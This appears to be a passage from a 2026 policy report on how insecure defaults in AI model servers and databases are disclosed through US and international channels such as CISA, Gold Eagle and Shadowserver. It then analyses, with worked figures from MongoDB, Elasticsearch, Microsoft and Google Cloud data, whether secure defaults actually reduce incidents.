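Flaws in code take a longer route. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), a set of slides on how CISA's disclosure team works, describes the first four of these steps:

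1. The team receives a report from a researcher or maker, or finds the flaw in public sources or through its own analysis.
2. It checks that the flaw is new and opens a case.
3. An analyst puts the researcher in touch with the maker, preferably through VINCE, a disclosure platform hosted at Carnegie Mellon University.
4. The maker checks the researcher's claims, and a laboratory assesses the technical impact if necessary.
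5. The flaw receives a CVE number, the maker releases an update and operators install it.

A report of an insecure default is most likely to be dropped when the product's maker checks the claims. CISA's chart of the process includes the question "Is this a real vulnerability?" at this stage. A maker who intended the behaviour can honestly answer no, as Anyscale did about Ray and Google did about its agents' permissions. Many large software companies also assign the CVE numbers for their own products. If a single operator has misconfigured a sound product, the product has no weakness that could be given a CVE number.

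Governments and companies can share lists of exposed machines without a CVE. Each entry gives an address, a port and the time when a scanner detected the service, but not the name of anyone who could change the setting. The list therefore usually goes to the company that owns the network, which has to identify its customer and forward the warning. The customer then has to find the person who runs the machine, and the server stays exposed if any of them ignores the warning.

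Nobody delivers advice on settings to the operators who need it. The furniture firm's employee would have had to look for the allied agencies' guidance, and she had no reason to think anything was wrong. Advice is more effective when it reaches the company that makes the product, as it did when AWS reduced the permissions in SageMaker's default role for new customers.

### The KEV catalog

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is the most forceful US channel. CISA started it in 2021 under a directive, BOD 22-01, that required federal civilian agencies to deal with each listed vulnerability by a deadline. Many companies also use the catalog to decide what to fix first.

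CISA adds a weakness to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and a clear fix, such as an update. A default that its maker considers intended often has no CVE number, even if many attackers are exploiting it. The number also matters for automation. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Platform* (2024) describes a service that helps agencies match the reports they receive with catalog entries. A report that a model server has no password can't be matched to an entry unless that weakness has a CVE number.

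Giving an insecure default a CVE number doesn't guarantee that users will apply the right fix. Ray's insecure default has its own CVE, but CISA listed Ray for a different flaw, and fixing that flaw doesn't make Ray require authentication.

American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026) reports security experts' warnings that AI-driven threats, outdated infrastructure and political fights over funding could fracture the numbering system. One panel called the system "weirdly fragile". If numbering slows down, a disputed default seems unlikely to get priority.

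### CISA's partnerships and the cuts

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to plan and exchange information with companies. In January 2025 the collaborative published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, after two exercises with AI companies and government agencies. The playbook explains what developers, providers and users of AI systems should include when they voluntarily report an incident or a vulnerability, and how CISA will share that information. If an operator discovers that its model server has been open for a month but finds no sign of an intruder, it has no incident to report and no obvious vulnerability.

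CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has lost many of the people who would handle reports of AI threats. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than a thousand people have left, including experts in AI security. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said the agency was ready for a leading role in the government's AI security work. But Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cites an industry source who said companies found it harder to know whom to contact at CISA with threat intelligence.

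State and local governments have lost support too. Many relied on the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the non-profit Center for Internet Security runs. An ISAC is a membership body through which a sector shares threat information. CISA withdrew part of the center's funding in March 2025 and ended its agreement with the center on 30 September. The MS-ISAC then began charging for membership, so a town with a small budget may no longer receive its warnings.

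### ANCHOR-CI

Companies that run critical infrastructure, such as water and power, also advise the government through councils. For almost twenty years these councils worked under a framework called CIPAC, which exempted them from some of the rules on federal advisory committees, including the rule requiring public meetings, so companies could discuss their weaknesses candidly. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, ended CIPAC in March 2025. The oil and gas sector then stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until DHS restored legal protections, according to the think tank FDD (2026).

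CIPAC's replacement is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. CISA published the formal notice on 1 July 2026, and CyberScoop reports that the framework will apply for at least two years. Operators and their government partners can form four types of council, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026). In February, Andersen said the new framework would allow working groups on particular topics and include operators who had no clear place under CIPAC.

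The government now has more control over the councils than it did under CIPAC, when each sector largely organised its own. CISA must approve the councils, their members and their leaders, and its director can appoint others. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* notes that supporters may see this as improving consistency and accountability, while others may question the increased federal oversight. That concern is reasonable, because companies that withheld information when they lost legal protection may also hesitate to speak frankly in a council whose membership the government controls.

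Configuration settings fall within ANCHOR-CI's purpose. A DHS filing quoted by Smart Cities Dive describes forums for "discussing potential vulnerabilities" and forming recommendations, so a council could recommend that its sector never run a model server without authentication. Members would still have to find and follow that advice, and it would not be directed at businesses outside the critical sectors, such as furniture shops.

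### The planned AI-ISAC

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. Most existing ISACs serve a sector such as finance or health care, and this would be the first for a technology, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AI companies would probably use it to share threat information with each other and brief the government, which could then alert other businesses.

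The government's planned AI information-sharing centre, the AI-ISAC, was still far from opening in February 2026. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Andersen described "a pre-decisional memo", gave no timetable, and wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already do. A separate private body also uses the name AI-ISAC.

IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that no new centre is needed, because attackers use AI as one tool among many and nobody has created an ISAC for phishing. It adds that the government can already share any intelligence it has on AI threats through the existing centres, which know their members' needs. The IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, would lose some of its role to a new centre, but its argument holds for attackers who *use* AI.

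The argument is weaker for attacks *on* AI systems. The ShadowRay campaign affected education, cryptocurrency and biopharma through the same setting in one program, Ray. Three sector bodies would each have had to discover and explain the problem, whereas a centre organised around the technology could have written one warning for all Ray users. The centre would still have needed a way to reach them, since most organisations that install Ray or Ollama would not be members.

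### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for weaknesses that AI models find in software. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, and the White House launched it on 14 July. The White House's launch statement (2026) names the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as the agencies involved. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* says the Treasury manages it, while *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says all three manage it jointly.

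The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is a response to a sudden increase in the number of flaws that people can find with AI. If five companies scan the same library, its volunteer maintainers may receive five reports of one flaw, along with some false ones. Gold Eagle is supposed to coordinate scanning, remove duplicates, confirm each flaw and decide which to fix first. A senior official told reporters that a team of government and industry engineers was doing this work, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

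Reports come in through VINCE, and CISA tells people with traditional vulnerability reports to keep using it as usual. Wiley Rein's alert adds that victims of an active attack should use existing incident channels. Participation is voluntary. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) points out that the launch statement left basic terms open, including who may take part, how long findings stay confidential, and whether software makers and operators must commit to fixing anything.

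Gold Eagle probably does not cover configuration. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refers to "software vulnerabilities" and "vulnerability patches" but does not mention settings. However, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the law on the agency's disclosure work defines a security vulnerability as "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help defeat a security control. A default value is plausibly an attribute of software, so there is an argument for a broader reading.

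Even that definition fits some defaults better than others. Langflow's automatic-login default defeated a control by letting every visitor past the login, whereas Ray had no login to defeat before version 2.52. The order doesn't state that it uses this definition. A misconfiguration at one firm is even less likely to qualify, because the clearinghouse would have no patch to distribute.

The same order also told CISA to issue binding directives and guidance for civilian agencies within 30 days. Directives are a better way to secure settings than Gold Eagle, which depends on voluntary cooperation, because CISA can use them to require particular settings, as it did for Microsoft 365 in BOD 25-01. According to Wiley Rein's alert, the directive that followed the order encouraged agencies to fix weaknesses in order of demonstrable risk.

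### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

CISA was not visibly part of the White House's AI task force at first, and *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency was still missing from public discussion of the group a month later. Experts warned that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA may be involved privately, but a company that wanted to report a dangerous default setting would now have to choose between CISA, the Treasury's clearinghouse and the task force, none of which has publicly taken responsibility for default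 settings.

The current arrangement for sharing threat information may not last. In late November the White House said it was reorganising its cyber operations and policy structure after a change of leadership, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

### Legal protection under the 2015 Act

A company that shares threat information takes a legal risk. It may reveal that its own systems were weak, and customers, shareholders or regulators could use this against it. Competitors who exchange information may also worry about antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for companies that share voluntarily with each other or with the government. (The Act's initials are the same as the agency's.) It:

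- protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules
- exempts such sharing from antitrust liability
- keeps the shared information out of public-records requests
- prevents regulators from using the information against the company that supplied it

To be protected from lawsuits, companies must remove personal information from the threat information they share. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) explains that this protection is strongest for information shared through designated DHS channels.

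Congress wrote the Act to last ten years and has since renewed it for a few months at a time, twice after letting it expire:

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap spending law |

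In early December 2026, the Act is still in force but due to expire within days. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) describes broad support among officials and industry for a long renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has resisted one and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035.

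Short renewals weaken the Act even while it is in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) notes that companies don't know whether they can rely on it in their long-term plans. One congressional staffer working on the legislation, quoted by CNAS, guessed that threat information sharing would fall by "maybe" 80 to 90% if the Act expired. Some sharing would continue under private contracts.

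The Act doesn't mention AI, and the Congressional Research Service identifies this as a possible subject for amendment. CNAS argues that companies don't know which AI-related problems the Act covers and that this uncertainty discourages them from sharing information. Its clearest example is distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. The Act may more easily cover insecure defaults, because it protects information about security vulnerabilities, a term it uses in the same broad sense as the law on CISA's disclosure work.

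Gold Eagle also faces legal uncertainty. A senior official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act, but Wiley Rein advises companies to check with lawyers whether the Act covers everything they do there. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank that submits vulnerabilities could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The risk is greater when a bank reports its own insecure settings, such as an open database, because it is admitting a mistake rather than reporting a flaw in somebody else's software.

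### Channels outside the US government

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation, scans the internet every day for exposed and vulnerable services. It sends free reports to network owners and to national response teams, which handle cyber incidents for a country. To receive the findings for a range of addresses, a network owner signs up and proves that it controls that range. The service is well suited to reporting insecure defaults. Many of its reports have long covered databases that respond without a password, whether or not the weakness has a CVE, and a scanner can recognise an open model server in the same way.

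The notices work best where the subscriber also runs the machines. A university that receives one can deal with the server on site. An internet provider notified about an Ollama server on a customer's home connection has to trace the customer, and has little incentive to do so. If the server's owner has used a tunnel, the notice goes to the tunnel company.

AI developers exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the forum announced an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This can help them recognise a group that misuses several companies' models. It is less useful for protecting an open Ollama or Ray server, because the makers of most model servers aren't members.

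AI developers also publish the threats they find. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign. Anthropic had detected the campaign through its own monitoring, and CNAS cites this as a reason to bring AI companies into sharing arrangements. MITRE accepts reports from companies through its AI Incident Sharing programme, and its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems includes ShadowRay. Entries in the catalogue do not need a CVE identifier, so they can describe attacks that depended entirely on a default setting.

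In March 2025, China's national centre for network security notices warned that the default configuration of Ollama, an AI software package, allowed unauthorised access, and that most people who ran it privately hadn't changed the settings. It advised them to restrict port 11434 to their own machine and add authentication, but operators had to see the notice to act on it.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw", which seems broad enough to include an insecure default. A manufacturer might still argue that an open interface is a feature, as Anyscale once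 did. But the duty doesn't depend on a CVE, so a manufacturer would still have to report an exploited vulnerability while its CVE was in dispute.

Countries also coordinate how they handle vulnerability reports. The day after Gold Eagle's launch, Japan's JPCERT Coordination Center and agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands issued joint guidance on disclosing vulnerabilities, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

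### Finding weaknesses or repairing them

The case for Gold Eagle rests on the claim that people can now find flaws much faster than they can repair them. Luta Security, which advises on vulnerability disclosure, says AI generates reports far faster than humans can validate and fix them, and that maintainers of free software are "drowning in the output". Its chief executive, Katie Moussouris, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could provide "real value if it is executed well" by checking reports, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected.

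Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, called the concern about validation "a bit outdated" because organisations have become better at separating real flaws from AI's mistakes. He saw more value in the government telling people about a weakness and what to do about it. Repair is slow at each stage because makers may rank fixes badly, volunteers run out of time, and operators often don't know which components they have. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after attackers had a working method.

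Critics doubt that this clearinghouse is the right remedy. Moussouris said CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon team that handles the reports, has too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be a "juicy target", and that the Treasury lacks the relationships that disclosure depends on. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, an AI coding security company, saw no need for the government to step in and argued that it should rebuild CISA, to which Congress had already assigned the role. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have launched their own coordination projects, so some of Gold Eagle's critics and supporters also have an interest in how much work it takes on.

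The government's supporters can fairly reply that although private projects can coordinate their own members, agencies know more about which industries foreign states and criminal gangs are targeting, and could use that knowledge to rank repairs. It is less certain that companies will contribute enough findings. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that industry participation could be one of the biggest challenges.

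Insecure defaults clearly take longer to fix than to find. Scanners index an open model server within hours, and closing it may take one changed line. Most of the delay comes from finding the owner and persuading them to act, and faster discovery doesn't shorten that. Even a direct warning can get lost inside an organisation. Luta Security cites CISA itself, whose Amazon cloud keys sat in a public GitHub repository for six months, as an example of what happens without procedures for routing and escalating reports.

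If Anyscale had accepted one report about Ray's default in 2023, thousands of notices to individual operators might have been unnecessary. Yet none of the new US bodies has said it will press makers to change defaults. Moussouris also urged the Treasury to "establish a baseline now to assess outcomes", because otherwise nobody would know whether Gold Eagle had helped.

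## Whether secure defaults reduce incidents

Judging a safer default requires a baseline like the one Moussouris wanted for Gold Eagle. A count of open systems taken after the change means little without one from before it, and even with both counts, something else that changed in between may explain the difference. Researchers therefore have to estimate what would have happened under the old default, for example from similar products whose defaults stayed the same.

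A safer default could lead to fewer open systems, fewer compromises or smaller losses. Open systems are the easiest to count because a scanner can find them from outside. Many victims never notice a compromise, and few publish their losses. A fall in open systems doesn't guarantee a fall in compromises. If attackers can hijack only 500 systems a month, they can find 500 among 50,000 open ones as easily as among 100,000.

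### How fast a new default spreads

Suppose a share s_old of systems is open under the old default, and a share s_new would be open under the safer one. Owners replace a share r of the old systems each year, and only new systems get the safer default. If the total number of systems stays the same, the share open after t years is:

s_new + (s_old − s_new)(1 − r)^t

The last factor is the share of old systems still running. With invented values of 0.8 for s_old, 0.1 for s_new and 0.3 for r, the share open after two years is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.49, or about 0.44. Although the new default is far better than the old one, it has delivered only about half of its eventual benefit by then.

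The result depends heavily on how quickly owners replace their systems, and on whether the maker also changes the old ones:

| Who gets the safer default | At the change | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New systems only; owners replace 30% a year | 80% | 59% | 44% | 22% |
| New systems only; owners replace 5% a year | 80% | 77% | 73% | 64% |
| New systems and half of the old ones; owners replace 30% a year | 45% | 35% | 27% | 16% |
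| New systems and all of the old ones | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A rented machine may last a year or two, but a company seldom replaces its whole cloud account. De Burgh and Kapoor announced Google's stronger defaults for new organisations only, so their case is closer to the second row than the first.

The last row assumes that a change reaches every old system at once, but an ordinary software update doesn't. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) tracked 527 million instances of flaws in CISA's KEV catalog in 2025. After 28 days, 35% were still unfixed, and about 9% looked likely to stay unfixed. If a safer default spread through old systems at the same speed, the open share in the example would fall to about 35% in four weeks and eventually to about 16%. That is much faster than waiting for old systems to be replaced. But the organisations in Verizon's data use scanners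 to find what needs fixing, and a hobbyist with an Ollama server probably doesn't.

When the number of systems is growing, the number of open ones can rise even if a safer default is working. Suppose the total in the example grows from 10,000 to 40,000 in the first year. Of the original systems, 7,000 are still running, and 5,600 of those are open. Another 3,300 of the 33,000 new systems are open. The number of open systems has risen from 8,000 to 8,900, although their share has fallen from 80% to 22%. Someone who saw only the two counts would conclude that the safer default had failed, but 32,000 systems would have been open under the old one.

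### MongoDB's open databases

MongoDB, a database used by many websites and apps, has the longest record of counts from before and after a change in defaults. Early versions accepted connections on every network address and did not require a password. A programmer, Roman Shtylman, raised the problem in February 2012. According to MongoDB's release notes, its official packages for the main families of Linux listened only on localhost by default from version 2.6, released in 2014. Its other downloads did so only from version 3.6, in late 2017, and passwords remained optional.

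In February 2015, students at Saarland University in Germany found nearly 40,000 exposed MongoDB databases, SecurityWeek reported. In July, Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!* counted nearly 30,000 that required no login. Most were on rented cloud machines, and John Matherly, Shodan's founder, guessed that people were starting them from images that still contained old versions of MongoDB. *Number of leaking MongoDB databases increasing* (Dissent, 2015) reported that the number had risen to at least 35,000 by mid-December, despite the new default.

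Matherly's second post, Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!*, found that the most common version among the open servers was 3.0.7, which was then nearly new. He concluded that many people were changing the default to something less secure, or upgrading while keeping an old configuration file. Both explanations are plausible, and the second is a weakness of any default delivered by an update, since settings in the operator's own file override it. But according to MongoDB's release notes, version 3.0 kept the old default unless it was installed from the official Linux packages, so some servers may have been open without their operators changing anything.

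The two Shodan counts also differ in which versions the open servers ran. In July, 40% of them, or about 12,000, ran version 1.8.1. In December that version was not among the five most common, so no more than 1,256 open servers ran it. Ordinary upgrades rarely happen that fast. A large group of machines may have gone offline, or the July figure may have been wrong. If the group did go offline, the number of other open servers rose from about 18,000 to more than 33,000 in five months. Neither post gives the total number of MongoDB servers, so the share that was open may have risen or fallen.

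In *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, Morag (2026) used Shodan to find more than 200,000 MongoDB servers on the internet, and 3,100 of them (about 1.5%) let anyone in. That is 91% fewer open servers than in December 2015.

The default may not account for all of the drop in open servers. Criminals had already attacked most of them before the 2017 change extended the default to every download. In early 2017 they hijacked over 33,000 MongoDB databases, according to SecurityWeek, nearly as many as Shodan had counted in all. They wiped the contents and left ransom notes, which gave owners a strong reason to secure their servers or abandon them. Many companies have also moved to hosted databases that require a login, and Morag may have defined an open server more strictly than Matherly did.

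Normal replacement could also explain the decline. If almost no new servers were open and owners replaced about 21% of the old ones each year, the number of open servers would fall from 35,000 to 3,100 in just over ten years. The safer default would then explain much of the decline, but the same two totals also fit a sudden drop in 2017 followed by little change. Yearly counts by version and type of installation would make it possible to tell which pattern occurred.

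There is no sign that attackers lost interest in the remaining open servers as targets became scarcer. They had wiped 1,416 of the 3,100 open servers and left ransom notes, usually demanding about $500. Morag also set up decoy databases in several places, and all of them had ransom notes within days. Total losses are unclear. Morag's upper estimate of $842,000 in ransom payments assumes that every owner whose database was intact had paid, but attackers might not have reached some of those servers yet.

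Morag, whose employer Flare sells monitoring for exposed systems, also found that container images can bring back the old behaviour. Over three months, a search turned up 763 images on Docker Hub with a command that makes MongoDB listen on every address. Most had a few hundred downloads, but two projects had more than 15,000 each. As with Ollama's container, the database becomes reachable from outside only once the operator publishes its port.

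### Elasticsearch and other databases

Elasticsearch, which companies use to search and analyse large collections of text, made a more complete change than MongoDB. Elastic's *Getting started with security enabled by default in three easy steps* (2021) announced that security features would be on by default from version 8.0. Elastic explained that databases had previously become exposed when someone built a trial on a local network with sample data and skipped security, the project became popular, and the same setup eventually went into production.

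There is less evidence on whether secure defaults reduce incidents. Shodan's *Elastic Data Exposure Grows to 3.2 PB* reported significant growth in the number of insecure Elasticsearch servers, but showing whether the new default slowed that growth would require a matching count of servers running version 8.0 or later. Measuring exposure by volume of data can also be misleading, because a few clusters can dominate the total. Shodan excluded about 11 suspicious clusters, possibly decoys, that each appeared to hold exactly 2 petabytes. Including them would have added about 22 petabytes to the reported 3.2.

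Another approach is to compare products with different defaults at the same time. *NoSQL security* (2022) tested several kinds of internet-accessible database. MySQL, CouchDB and Cassandra, which require a login, did better in most cases than products that had no login or left it off. MongoDB did worst, with 83.3% of cases classed as compromised. These results are expected if defaults matter, but PostgreSQL came second worst, and Matherly had named it among the databases with fairly secure defaults. People also choose these products for different jobs, such as holding a bank's accounts or running a student's experiment, so the owners' skill and caution differ along with the defaults.

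### Buckets, sign-ins and macros

Amazon's 2023 change, which blocked public access to new buckets by default, would allow a much better study. A researcher could compare buckets created in the same region a few weeks before and after the change. Their owners would be similar, so a sudden drop in public buckets would most likely be due to the default. Amazon has the creation dates, which outside scanners usually can't see, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

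Since October 2019, Microsoft has given new business customers default sign-in protections, called security defaults, which require staff to register a second proof of identity, such as a phone app. In May 2022, it reported that organisations with these protections suffered 80% less compromise than its customers as a whole, though this comparison does not isolate the protections' effect. Microsoft then began extending them to older customers who had never configured an alternative.

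A second proof of identity stops someone who has only a password, so the protections must account for some of that 80%. How much is uncertain, because the protected organisations already differed from the others. Many were new and small, which may have made them less attractive to attackers. Organisations that switched the protections off often did so because they relied on old programs that can't handle a second proof of identity, and those programs were themselves a risk. Microsoft could have enrolled older customers in the new scheme in a random order and compared the groups, but its published figure does not come from such a comparison.

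Attackers have also found ways around such protections. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) includes cases in which criminals phoned a company's help desk, pretended to be employees and persuaded staff to reset both the password and the second proof of identity. Deception by phone began 17% of the cloud intrusions that Google's Mandiant handled in the second half of 2025. Another 21% began with access that the victim had granted to a third party, often through a stolen token that lets one service act in another without signing in. A phone call takes more effort than trying a list of stolen passwords, so attackers can reach fewer organisations this way, but a successful attack may do just as much damage.

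The clearest case of attackers changing methods involves Office macros, small programs stored inside documents. Criminals had used them for years to infect the computers of people who opened email attachments. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. It began the change in April, paused it in July after users complained, and resumed later that month. The email security company Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of macros in attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while their use of other file types, such as disc images and Windows shortcuts, rose by nearly 175%.

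Most of that decline came before the block had reached most users, so the default can't have caused it by stopping attacks. Attackers may have moved away from macros early because they knew the change was coming. Microsoft had also told customers in 2021 that it would disable an older type of macro, and a few large criminal groups send so much email that the totals can shift when one of them changes its methods.

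The two percentages can't be subtracted because they start from different numbers. If attackers had started with 1,000 macro campaigns and 200 of the other kind, the changes would mean 660 fewer of the first and 350 more of the second, replacing a little over half of the lost campaigns. If they had started with 400 of the other kind, the increase would be 700 and there would be no net reduction. The figures also count only attempts, so they don't measure whether people opened the new attachments as readily as the old ones.

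Displacement would probably be smaller for open model servers, because someone looking for free computing power takes whatever is available with little effort and may not have the skill or patience for a harder target. A group that wants a particular company's data, however, will try another route.

### Whether defaults explain the gap between AI frameworks

The response rates that Hou and colleagues measured don't consistently match whether a product requires a login or key by default. Ollama, which has no login, responded to strangers in 80% of cases, while Open WebUI, which asks visitors to sign in, did so in 0.5%. But Ray had no login in April 2025, and only one of the 188 sampled services built with Ray Serve, its component for running models, responded. vLLM doesn't require a key by default either, and its rate was under 3%.

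The low rate may partly reflect which port the researchers probed. They looked for Ray Serve on port 8000, but Ray's management interface normally uses port 8265, so many requests may have gone to the wrong port. A low rate can therefore mean that the default is safe or that the probe was poorly matched to the product.

High response rates can also mislead. Jupyter Notebook responded in 14% of cases, although it has required a token or password by default since 2016. But the only Jupyter endpoint that responded gives system information such as the version number. None of the 19 endpoints for files and sessions responded on any of the 379 sampled servers. If those probes worked properly, probably fewer than 1% of exposed Jupyter servers were truly open. This result supports requiring a login by default more strongly than the 14% rate does, and it comes from a product that lets users run code.

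The survey has a more basic limit for this purpose, which is that it covered only services already exposed to the internet. A default that makes a program listen on localhost keeps most installations out of the sample entirely, and those that remain are the ones somebody opened. Take two invented products:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Default address | Localhost only | Every address |
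| Installations exposed to the internet | 1% | 40% |
| Exposed installations that respond to strangers | 80% | 3% |
| All installations that respond to strangers | 0.8% | 1.2% |

A scan of exposed servers would make product A look 27 times worse, even though a randomly chosen installation of A is less likely to be open. A researcher would need to know how many installations each real product has to rank them by their defaults, and download counts are a poor substitute.

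Hou and colleagues found some direct signs of operators overriding a default. The image generator ComfyUI listens only on localhost unless the operator starts it with an option that opens it to the network. Among ComfyUI servers that revealed details of their hardware, 41.28% were reachable without a login because of that option. The base of this percentage is unclear, because the survey's own rates imply that the sample contained about 17 servers that revealed these details, and no whole number out of 17 gives 41.28%. Still, the finding shows that a safe listening address does not protect operators who want to reach their server from other machines, so they also need a login that is on by default.

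Llamafile, which packs a model and its server into a single file, had a response rate as high as Ollama's, with 29 of 36 sampled servers responding. But only 39 Llamafile servers were exposed, so that rate amounts to about 30 machines, while for Ollama it makes the problem widespread.

### No before-and-after count for Ray or agent tools

Ray's change to authentication by default could provide the missing test of whether secure defaults reduce incidents, but the existing exposure counts aren't comparable, and the new default won't fully apply until version 2.61. Monthly counts of Ray dashboards that accept requests without a token, broken down by version, could let researchers compare new and old clusters at the same time. That would remove most of the effect of changes in attackers' behaviour or Ray's popularity.

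For agent tools, the only evidence is a snapshot. Kraishan examined the code of MCP servers in 2026 and estimated, after correcting for the scanner's errors, that 6.8% exposed their functions without authentication. The uncorrected scan had overstated the rate of one type of flaw, which lets outsiders insert commands, by a factor of six. Because the 6.8% comes from reading code, it estimates the share of servers that would be open if run on a reachable machine, not the share that are actually open.

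Kraishan traces most of the problem to three recurring lines of code. One makes the server listen on every address, another accepts requests from any website, and the third explicitly turns authentication off. Kraishan blames the templates and frameworks that developers start from, and argues that changing those would be the easiest way to reduce the risk across all MCP servers. That is probably right about templates, since a developer who copies one inherits all three lines. But a line that turns authentication off means that the framework had it on, or at least offered it. In those cases somebody overrode a safe default, so a new framework default would help only if the templates changed as well.

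### What incident reports say about causes

Since direct tests are scarce, companies often point to the share of incidents that begin with a misconfiguration or a weak password. If secure defaults work, those shares should fall. In Google Cloud's latest figures, they do:

| How attackers got in | Google Cloud customers, first half of 2025 | Google Cloud customers, second half of 2025 | Mandiant's cloud cases, second half of 2025 |
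|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or absent credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% | Counted under identity (83%) |
| Misconfiguration | 29.4% | 21.0% | 7% |
| Exposed interface | 11.8% | 4.9% | Not listed separately |
| Flaw in software | 2.9% | 44.5% | 2% |

Google Cloud attributes the change "potentially" to its secure-by-default strategy and better credential protection, which it says pushed attackers towards harder methods. Google stands to benefit from this explanation, and it had better evidence available than the proportions it published.

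When one cause of incidents becomes more common, the other causes' shares of the total shrink even if those causes are just as common as before. Excluding software flaws shows how much of the decline is due to this effect. Among the remaining incidents, weak credentials accounted for 48.5% in the first half of the year and 49.0% in the second, while misconfiguration rose from 30% to 38%. Only exposed interfaces declined, from 12% to 9%.

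Google Cloud publishes percentages but not the number of incidents. The smallest totals that produce those percentages exactly are 34 incidents in the first half and 81 in the second, though larger totals would also fit. If the smallest totals are correct, incidents caused by misconfiguration rose from 10 to 17, those caused by weak credentials rose from 16 to 22, and those caused by exposed interfaces stayed at 4. With samples of that size, chance alone could produce the 8-point fall in misconfiguration's share of incidents. Google Cloud also notes that the data covers a subset of activity and may not represent all customers.

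The timing doesn't fit well either. Google's stronger defaults for new organisations and its automatic disabling of leaked keys both began in mid-2024, before either period. A default that reaches customers gradually should have a gradual effect, not a fifteenfold jump in the share of software attacks from one half-year to the next. A simpler explanation is that attackers had some very useful flaws to exploit. One of them, in a widely used website component called React, became public in December 2025, and criminals were using it to install cryptocurrency miners within about 48 hours. In an unofficial commentary, a Google employee suggested that, rather than a surge in flaws found with AI, "a dozen more mundane answers may be correct" (Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026)).

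The ranking is very different in Mandiant's cases, published in the same report. Identity problems such as phishing and stolen credentials accounted for 83% of these cases, and software flaws for only 2%. Mandiant investigates serious intrusions across many clouds and online office services, often at large companies, while Google's data includes a lot of automated cryptocurrency mining. Neither dataset is a good guide to open model servers, which could be classified as weak credentials, misconfiguration or exposed interfaces, depending on who classifies them.

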